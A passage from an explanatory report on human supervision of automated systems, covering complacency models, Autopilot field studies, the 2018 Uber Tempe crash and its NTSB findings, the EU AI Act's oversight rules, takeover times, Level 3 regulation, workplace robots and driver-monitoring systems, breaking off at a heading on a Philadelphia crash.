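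### When checking less is reasonable

It makes sense to check a reliable machine less often. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that missing a failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To call a person complacent, a researcher needs to know how often that person should have checked the machine.

A simple model gives a standard for slow faults. Suppose each check costs c in lost time, failures arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, and an unnoticed failure costs d for every hour it lasts. If the person checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is:

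c/T + λdT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/λd). Because of the square root, a machine that fails 100 times less often should be checked only 10 times less often. A warehouse supervisor can therefore sensibly make a tenth as many checks on such a machine, but making a fiftieth as many would be complacent.

The model does not hold for driving, where a failure can become a crash within seconds. A driver who looks up once a minute will miss most failures, however rare they are, so looking less often does not become safe as the car improves. It still seems safe to the driver, because almost every glance away ends without harm.

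### Failure rates for the machine and watcher together

A machine's failure harms someone only if the watcher misses it. If λ is the machine's failure rate and m is the share of failures that the watcher misses, the rate of unhandled failures is λ × m. The table uses assumed numbers to compare two machines.

| | Less reliable machine | More reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine failures | One per 100 hours | One per 10,000 hours |
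| Share the watcher misses | 10% | 60% |
| Failures nobody handles | One per 1,000 hours | One per 16,700 hours |
| Failures the watcher catches | One per 111 hours | One per 25,000 hours |

Although the machine fails 100 times less often, unhandled failures have become only about 17 times rarer. A developer who assumed that the watcher would still miss 10% of failures would predict one unhandled failure per 100,000 hours, which is about a sixth of the actual rate.

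A more reliable machine usually makes the machine and its watcher safer as a pair, even if the person watches less closely. Someone who starts out missing 10% of failures can get at most ten times worse, so a 100-fold improvement in the machine leaves the pair at least ten times safer. A small improvement can make the pair less safe. If a machine that fails once every 100 hours becomes three times more reliable, but the watcher's misses rise from 10% to 40%, unhandled failures rise from one per 1,000 hours to one per 750.

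Adding a watcher still helps if they prevent more harm than they cause. This means λ(1 − m) must exceed e, the rate at which the watcher turns a safe situation into a dangerous one, for example by grabbing the wheel needlessly. This assumes all failures are about equally serious. With the less reliable machine in the table, the watcher does some good even if they cause harm once every 200 hours, but with the more reliable one, they must cause harm less than once in 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work.

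A company may also leave out automatic safeguards because a person is watching the machine. If that person misses 60% of failures, and leaving out the safeguards raises the rate of dangerous failures by more than two-thirds, the watched machine is more dangerous than an unwatched one with the safeguards. Uber made such a decision before its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### Evidence from drivers on real roads

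The best-known evidence against complacency in cars is an MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Fridman, Brown and colleagues. They recorded the owners of 21 Teslas over about 323,000 miles, roughly 112,000 of them with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on. From the moments when drivers took back control, they picked out the tricky ones, where the car was heading for trouble it could not handle. The drivers responded in time in every case. The researchers called this functional vigilance, meaning that people paid enough attention to do the job, even if they did not watch the road the whole time.

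Tricky moments came about once every 9.2 miles, or every nine minutes at 60 mph, so these drivers were often reminded that the car needed them, much like the volunteers whose automation kept changing. The result is good evidence that people can supervise a car that often needs help, but little evidence of how the same drivers would do in a car that needs help once a month. The owners were also early buyers who knew that cameras were recording them, and because the study started from moments when drivers took over, it could have missed problems they never noticed.

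Other road studies suggest that drivers become complacent. For *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers. After a month with Volvo's Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as when they first got the car. Drivers had plenty of rest during that month, so long periods of continuous monitoring are a poor explanation for the change. However, the sample was small, and the researchers did not count missed hazards.

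Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), also at MIT, studied where drivers looked in the seconds before and after they switched Autopilot off, on 290 occasions. With Autopilot on, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did just after taking over, and they did not compensate with longer looks ahead. Both MIT findings can be true, since drivers may look away more and still look up in time when problems occur every few miles. Drivers must also react in time once they look up, though, and those in the 2026 simulator study of hands-off driving reacted late.

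Researchers also disagree about whether more automation always makes people worse at recovering from a failure. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that, as machines took over more of a job, routine performance improved but people coped worse when the automation failed. The loss was greatest once the machine began choosing or carrying out actions instead of only presenting information. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found no such trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator, and questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks carry over to complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested for the trade-off.

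The dispute is a good reason not to assume that complacency is inevitable. Nuclear operators work in crews, train for years and have instruments designed for diagnosing faults. A motorist supervising a car has none of these advantages, so the nuclear result gives little reason to expect that motorists will avoid complacency.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

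| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Moving along the next lane, or stationary after each switch |
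| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane; an alert sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement into the car's lane.

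Uber had programmed the one-second hold to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard again or the driver could take over, but the software didn't tell the driver that the hold had begun. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber was relying on the safety driver to deal with the emergencies that its software handled worst.

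Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. Taken at face value, the results imply that a safety driver would have needed to prevent at least 17 of 20 such crashes to make up for the braking Uber had disabled.

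An attentive driver could probably have prevented this crash. The NTSB estimates that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the same stretch of road. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

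The NTSB called this long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and several details fit that explanation. The software had been driving for only 19 minutes since its last disengagement, and investigators found no sign of fatigue. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. But she may have watched the phone from her first week alone in the car. Nobody can show that she paid less attention as her trust grew, because investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any of her earlier recordings.

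### Safety drivers at Uber before and after the crash

Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, including on a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road. Uber banned phones and told its drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. Its rules allowed ten hours of driving a day and required a break only after four and a half hours at a stretch, although people usually get worse at spotting what they are watching for within half an hour.

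When Vasquez began her training, two people rode in each car. One watched the road from behind the wheel, and the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. A new tablet had made the note-taking simpler, and having one person per car let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

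With the change, Uber gave a lone driver a second task that required looking away from the road. The 1993 experiment suggests this was a bad idea, because people in it became complacent only when they had other tasks to do. Uber also lost the second person watching the road. If two watchers each miss 60% of failures independently, both miss only 36%. In practice their misses would not be independent, because both have seen the same car perform well, and the 2010 review found automation bias in teams too. The passenger may have helped more by making it harder for the driver to watch television.

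Uber had reason to know that phones were a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its rule on phone use, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The evidence came from cameras inside the cars, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a possible violation. Vasquez had no disciplinary record and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

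The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little to counter complacency, and it attributed all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

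Uber resumed testing nine months later at no more than 25 mph. It put two people back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that report a driver who looks away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second hold. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with newer software, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Several of these changes would help even if the driver were looking at a phone.

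### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The camera in the car recorded where she looked, but a phone at the bottom of the console was outside its view. Which phone she was looking at matters for blame, because work messages would have been a distraction that Uber supplied.

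*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology in a similar way, by taking the moral and legal blame for a failure they had limited control over. The people who designed and managed the system, who may have had more control, then escape attention.

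Elish's first full example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room gave them no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that misleadingly stayed full. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she points out that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and that the control room's designers had made the mistakes likely.

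The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's argument. Only Vasquez, the person nearest the crash, was criminally punished, although other people at Uber had disabled the automatic braking, removed the second operator and neglected the cameras. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was inevitable with one person in the car. But Elish's concept is about people with limited control, and Vasquez had enough to prevent this crash. She knew that Uber banned phones, and the prosecutor said that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

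It seems fair to hold Vasquez responsible and still find the outcome lopsided. Uber could predict that some drivers would stop watching, because it had already caught 18 using phones. A company that knows how often its safeguard fails and still removes the others bears responsibility for the result, whatever the driver did. The NTSB described Uber's part at length, but its job is to find causes, and US law bars the use of its reports in damages claims. Elish's argument applies more fully to silent failures that leave even an attentive driver too little time to act.

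### Laws that require a human overseer

Arizona required less of companies that tested with a person in the car. Companies testing with nobody inside had to file a statement that their vehicles met certain requirements, such as being able to reach a minimal risk condition. Uber had a safety driver in each car, so it did not have to file one. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona make every developer apply for permission to test. The application would include a plan for managing the risk that operators stop paying attention, and experts would review it before the state granted permission.

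Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. The policies can then do harm, because having a human in the loop makes a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposes that institutions show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is justified and that human oversight of it works. He writes about decisions such as who receives a benefit. Officials making these decisions usually have more time to think than drivers do, so his objection applies more strongly to moving machines.

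Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The awareness provision looks weak, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent automation bias. The requirement that oversight be effective could help more if regulators read it strictly. A provider would then have to produce evidence that overseers catch failures when failures occur as often as they will in service.

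Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Some systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

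Even then, Article 14 will apply directly to few of the machines discussed here. The AI Act left cars and drones to the EU's existing vehicle and aviation laws from the start, and the Omnibus has now done much the same for machinery, which includes industrial robots. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official reason, that applying the machinery regulation and the AI Act together might lead to overlaps. The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery rules. Those requirements will determine whether a robot's maker has to show that the person watching it will notice a failure.

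## How long a person needs to take back control

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to take control before it causes harm. Researchers usually measure takeover time from when an alert sounds or a hazard appears until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. A simulator records that first action exactly, but the driver may not yet have the car safely under control.

### The steps of a takeover

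In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) divide taking back control into several steps. The driver perceives the alert or hazard, works out what it means, chooses a response, gets hands and feet to the controls, and acts. The driver then has to steady the car and fit back into the traffic. Some steps overlap, since people can reach for the wheel while they look up.

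Inattentive drivers can look back at the road quickly. Louw (2016) had 75 people supervise a simulated Level 2 car and used fog on the screens and extra tasks to draw some of them away from the driving. When a hazard began to develop, the groups first looked in different places, but those differences disappeared within a second. The groups did not differ in crashes. Drivers who crashed in the first critical event had looked around erratically, so how they searched the scene may have mattered more than how soon they began.

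Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the request to take over, especially when their arms had far to move.

Understanding the traffic seems to be the slowest step in taking back control. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite research on real roads in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to watch the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving. A driver can have both hands on the wheel long before that without knowing what is in the next lane.

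One study shows what drivers try to find out while taking back control. Eight professional assessors, who train driving examiners in the Netherlands, rode through real traffic jams in the back of a Renault Espace. They had a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, while a hidden driver in front played the part of a Level 3 system. The assessors thought aloud as they received 54 calm takeover requests and 34 urgent ones. On a request, they checked their mirrors for traffic behind them and escape routes, and looked for the reason for the request. When nothing seemed wrong, some were confused, and one wondered whether he had missed something.

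Bazilinskyy and colleagues did not time these takeovers. The assessors kept watching the road while the system drove, although they were allowed to look away, and they took back control 43 times without being asked. One attributed his alertness to his profession, and another thought ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. Someone who had spent ten minutes watching a film would first have to work out what was happening on the road, which these assessors already knew.

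### Measured takeover times

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers' times vary more than this standard deviation suggests, because it measures only the variation among the averages.

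The table shows how takeover times changed when researchers varied one thing within an experiment.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Reading or watching something, hands free | 0.29 s slower |
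| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |
| Receiving a request rather than none | 0.58 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| A request with sound or vibration rather than only a visual one* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer experiments.

Drivers take longer to resume control when the situation is less urgent, averaging 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. In one experiment, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds, while in another they took 19.8 seconds to respond to a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they see a need to do. With time to spare, people check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. The overall mean of 2.72 seconds therefore combines hurried and unhurried responses, and it would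 be a poor figure to design a car around.

Age had no consistent effect, even though older people generally react more slowly. Older drivers may compensate by being more cautious or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

Some features of the experiments make the averages too low. Researchers left participants who never reacted out of the mean. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many had practised, whereas a motorist facing a first emergency takeover has not. Other features may push the averages up. Only five experiments used a real car, and people in a simulator may react more slowly because they are in no danger. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study that found faster responses than in simulators.

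Drivers who take over quickly may still drive unsafely. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. An earlier review of 11 studies found that drivers given more time took over more slowly but better, and concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds. Another review, of 17 studies, considered ten seconds adequate.

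Crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average ones. Suppose that takeover times average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds between drivers, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 100 would then need more than 6.6 seconds, and one in 1,000 more than 9.2. This hypothetical example excludes drivers who are asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot establish how much time drivers need to take over safely.

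### How much road a delay uses up

At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second. If a driver takes t seconds to start braking at speed v, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate a, the total stopping distance is:

vt + v²/2a

The table assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared. The last column is for 60 km/h (37 mph), a common speed limit for Level 3 systems.

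| Delay before braking | Road covered during the delay at 70 mph | Total distance to stop from 70 mph | Total distance to stop from 37 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 m | 101 m | 37 m |
| 3 seconds | 94 m | 164 m | 70 m |
| 10 seconds | 313 m | 383 m | 187 m |

A car travelling at 70 mph takes about 70 metres to stop once the driver brakes, so a delay of more than about 2.2 seconds adds more distance than the braking does. If a stopped car comes into view 120 metres ahead, a driver who brakes after one second stops with 19 metres to spare. A driver who brakes after three seconds hits it at about 55 mph. A driver who needs ten seconds to react hits it at 70 mph, more than six seconds before they would have braked.

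These distances matter most when the automation has failed to detect the hazard. If the car detects a problem early enough and keeps driving safely until the driver takes over, a ten-second delay may do no harm.

### The time that Level 3 rules allow

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, normally requires a Level 3 car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after it issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car then begins to stop by itself. For planned events, such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, the car must issue the request early enough that it can still stop before it gets there. If a collision is imminent, the car must take emergency action without waiting for the driver. After a severe fault in the car or its driving system, it may begin to stop immediately.

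Ten seconds is more than three times the average response time in the experiments, so nearly everyone who responds at all should be able to take the wheel in time. But drivers needed 15 seconds or more before their gaze returned to normal, so some will be driving before they fully understand the traffic around them. The stop at the end protects people who do not respond, though it does less for a driver who responds quickly and misjudges the situation.

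Regulation 157 originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, an amendment adopted in 2022 allows up to 130 km/h (81 mph) if the car can change lanes as part of its emergency stop. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one. A map can show a tunnel 361 metres ahead, but the car's sensors may not detect a fallen ladder at that range, so the car has to handle the ladder without the driver's help.

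Frequent takeovers have also made Level 3 less attractive to buyers. Systems tend to hand control back to the driver at roadworks and tunnels and in bad weather. Some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 features, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions they work in.

### Designing the warning

Sound or vibration works better than a message on a display, which a driver looking at a phone may not see. Beyond that, the choice of warning made relatively little difference in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. Warnings that indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers respond faster, although they might improve what drivers do next. Zhang and colleagues recommend focusing on driver training and longer-range sensors instead of new kinds of alert. They also recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent.

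Prendez compared two warnings in a simulator study of 36 drivers. While a Level 3 system drove, they joined a video meeting on a tablet and helped choose slides for a presentation. Near the end of the meeting, roadworks blocked their lane. Six seconds before the roadworks, half received an emergency-style warning with a red icon and beeps that continued until they began to change lanes. The other half received a planned-style warning 15 seconds before, with a yellow icon and two beeps.

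Drivers took an average of 1.92 seconds to respond to the emergency warning and 4.42 seconds to respond to the planned warning. Responses to the emergency warning also varied less. Prendez concludes that in-car warnings given just before a critical event need to be striking and urgent to be effective.

Drivers who received the planned warning still had more time left when they responded, averaging about 10.6 seconds before the roadworks compared with 4.1 seconds for the others. At 70 mph, those times correspond to about 330 metres and 130 metres. The two warnings differed in both style and timing, so the experiment can't show how much of the others' faster response came from the red icon and continuous beeping, and how much from having only six seconds. Testing each style at both distances would separate the two effects. Until then, the safest conclusion is that a car should warn early when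 it can and become more insistent if the driver does not respond.

Prendez counted any first response, such as a hand movement, so these times do not measure how soon drivers were ready to change lanes. Drivers who had spent longer looking at the tablet before the warning tended to respond more slowly.

A car could also keep people informed about the road before they have to take over. In Pandey (2021), *Buzz Buzz*, people played the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated self-driving car while some of them felt vibration patterns that represented what was happening on the road. Those who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the road correctly, even though they looked up less often, and they seemed to play just as well. Nobody had to take over, so the experiment does not show whether the extra awareness would save time. The Dutch assessors' confusion suggests another easy improvement,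 which is to tell drivers why the car is asking them to take over.

### Failures that come without a warning

With a takeover request, the designer decides when the driver's time to respond starts. In a silent failure, the car gives no warning and keeps moving towards the hazard before the driver notices anything wrong. Even a driver who has seen the hazard may wait to find out whether the car will respond. Suppose a hazard comes into view six seconds ahead. If the driver takes two seconds to notice it, waits two more for the car to brake and then needs 1.5 seconds to act, half a second is left for the manoeuvre.

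In the Volvo test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it, which shows how dangerous that wait can be. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) timed each driver's reactions from video of the experiment. The test car was following another vehicle at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). Drivers could first see the object from a crest about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The vehicle ahead then hid it until about three seconds before impact, when that vehicle swerved out of the lane.

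Most drivers noticed the object early. Among the 60 drivers in the groups that Pipkorn and colleagues compared directly, the typical driver looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object but began to steer only about 1.5 seconds before. Very few braked. At the braking rate assumed above, a driver had to brake within 1.7 seconds of the swerve to stop in time, so anyone who waited longer had to steer to avoid the object.

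Telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no measurable difference to whether they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers told to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go. The drivers told to hold the wheel also did not steer any earlier. About half of the drivers who crashed never began to steer, and roughly a third never had a hand on the wheel in the final seconds.

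Trust separated the groups much more clearly. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who said they had highly trusted the car to handle the situation. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed, and they typically began steering 0.8 seconds earlier than the high-trust drivers. But drivers gave these ratings after the event, so crashing may have affected their answers.

Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver has to understand that action is needed, and that watching the road and holding the wheel do not ensure this. Nearly all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that this expectation delays drivers because people constantly predict what they are about to see and act when the scene departs from the prediction. A driver who expects the car to brake is not alarmed when an obstacle grows larger in the windscreen, because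 the same thing happens just before a car brakes. By the time the scene looks wrong, it may be too late to avoid the obstacle. This explanation fits the delays, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Keeping hands on the wheel may still help in other failures. If the automation suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel may resist by reflex, before working out what has happened. When the hazard is a stationary object in the lane, the driver feels no pull on the wheel to trigger that reflex.

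Pipkorn and colleagues call the event in their experiment a system limitation rather than a silent failure because they had told drivers that the car might not react to such objects. The two look the same to the driver, as with the Ford cruise control that ignores some stationary vehicles by design.

Victor and colleagues conclude that either the automation should not depend on the driver at all, or the driver must have no doubt that it is only an assistant and needs an active driver in charge. Some cars can make this clear by being less capable. Pipkorn and colleagues think drivers who occasionally have to correct the steering are likely to trust the system less and stay more involved, though manufacturers may struggle to sell such a car.

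A failure without a warning is even worse at Level 3, where the driver may be reading. The driver's ten seconds to take over begin with the car's request, so they don't help if the car never issues one. A Level 3 car therefore has to detect nearly all of its own failures. Some Teslas, which are Level 2, have issued no request when poor visibility impaired their cameras.

### Drones and robots working beside people

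Drone operators often have less time than drivers. If an operator spots a wire ten metres ahead of a drone flying at 15 metres a second, the drone will reach it in about 0.7 seconds. If the motors fail, the drone hits the ground in about 2.5 seconds from a height of 30 metres, or 1.4 seconds from ten metres, ignoring air resistance. A distant operator has even less time, because the video and the commands take time to travel. The time available also depends heavily on the fault, and if the drone can still hover, the operator may have minutes.

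Robots that share a workspace with people can leave almost no time to take back control. A robot arm moving at one metre a second reaches a person half a metre away in half a second. The fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data was 0.69 seconds, and the drivers in those studies usually had a single, obvious event to respond to. Someone with a finger already on the stop button might react faster than a driver who has to move a foot to the brake, but cannot count on reacting within half a second after an hour of uneventful watching.

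The gap a supervisor needs between a person and a robot can be estimated in the same way as a car's stopping distance. If the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves at one metre a second towards each other, the gap shrinks by 2.6 metres every second. With an automatic sensor that triggers the brakes within a tenth of a second, it shrinks by up to 26 centimetres before braking starts. With a supervisor who takes one second to react, it shrinks by 2.6 metres, and with one who takes 2.7 seconds, the average for drivers, it shrinks by seven. The robot's braking distance must be added to each figure. Few workplaces where people and robots handle the same parts have room to keep them seven metres apart.

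Pressing stop may not make the machine safe either. A humanoid robot that loses its balance takes roughly a second to reach the floor, and cutting its power could bring it down on the person the supervisor was trying to protect. Protection against hazards this fast has to be built in, through automatic braking, limits on speed and force, or a barrier. A supervisor can still help with slower decisions, such as clearing people from an area before the robot enters it or withdrawing a robot that has started to behave oddly.

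## Systems that check whether the driver is watching

Level 2 cars depend on drivers to catch what the software misses, so carmakers install driver monitoring systems to keep drivers watching. These systems use sensors and software to infer whether the driver is attentive, and they issue alerts if not. Two fatal crashes in 2024 show that a driver can satisfy such a system and still not notice a stopped car ahead.

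### From steering torque to cameras

The older method measures torque, the turning force that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. If the car detects none for a set time, it warns the driver to hold the wheel. The hands-on mode of Ford's BlueCruise works this way and shows its first warning after 15 seconds.

Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. Monitoring torque may not even keep drivers' hands on the wheel. According to the NTSB, a Tesla that crashed in Williston, Florida, had been on Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

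Hands-free systems need a camera instead. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on top of the steering column faces the driver. Software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze from the eyes and head, then assigns it to a zone such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central touchscreen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive. After five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere, the alerts begin:

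1. The car shows a visual warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, where the warning appears, the chime waits another three seconds.
2. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a signal that the driver can feel.
3. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

A look at the windscreen lasting just 0.2 seconds normally resets the five-second timer.

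A torque sensor detects a hand on the wheel and a camera tracks which way the eyes are pointing, but neither measures whether the driver has understood the scene. In the Volvo test-track experiment, 21 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object they hit, and a gaze camera would probably have classed them all as attentive.

The Mach-E's camera system is not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness either. Ford has a separate feature that checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it works only when the driver is steering.

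### The San Antonio crash

The Ford in San Antonio was travelling at about 75 mph on a straight, lit stretch of motorway, where the stopped Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver had bought the car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

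The car warned him twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, but it recorded his gaze in detail only for the last five seconds. The table shows how Ford's rule would treat the glances in those five seconds if the timer started at zero.

| Where the driver looked | For how long | Ford's five-second timer | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | Reaches 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
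| Road | 0.4 s | Resets to zero | 1.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | Reaches 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | Resets to zero | 3.0 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | Reaches 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road, until impact | 0.2 s | Resets to zero | 4.0 s |

The timer never passed 1.6 seconds, so the car gave no alert. Its software rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although he had spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. (Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB puts his looks at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds in total, which would make the rating even worse.)

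Each of his glances at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the longest that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, recommends for tasks on in-car devices. But between glances he looked at the road too briefly to see that the Honda was not moving. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people briefly viewed driving scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials.

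Under Ford's rule, a driver could look at the road for a fifth of a second every five seconds, or about 4% of the time, and never receive an alert.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, tests for repeated short glances away from the road as well as long ones. The limit is a total of ten seconds of looking away within any 30-second period, and the count resets only when the driver looks ahead for two seconds. If the San Antonio driver had continued the pattern of his last five seconds, he would have reached the limit after about 12 seconds, because none of his looks at the road lasted long enough to reset the count.

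The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit. To get this figure, it added the four seconds in the table to the two long glances that triggered the alerts, each of which lasted at least five and possibly eight seconds. But the first alert came 29 seconds before the impact, so most of the glance that triggered it happened before the last 30 seconds began. Counting only the time within those 30 seconds gives 10 to 13 seconds, which just reaches the limit.

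Euro NCAP's rule applies to any 30-second period, though, and both long glances, which together lasted 10 to 16 seconds, fit inside the 30 seconds that ended with the second alert. The rule would therefore have called for a warning at least eight seconds before the impact, unless the driver had looked ahead for two full seconds between the glances. Nobody knows whether he did, because the car kept no detailed record of that period.

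A warning at that point would have left enough time, because by braking hard on the dry road he could have stopped even if he had started 2.4 seconds before the impact. But Ford's system also alerted him eight seconds before the impact, and he soon went back to the screen. What a driver has to do to stop the alert may therefore matter more than how early it comes. Looking at the lit, straight road for two seconds would have given him a much better chance of noticing the Honda than a 0.2-second glance.

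Euro NCAP's rule has gaps too. It also covers single glances away of more than three seconds, but a driver could stay within both limits while looking away almost 60% of the time, by alternating just under three seconds away with two seconds ahead.

### The Philadelphia crash

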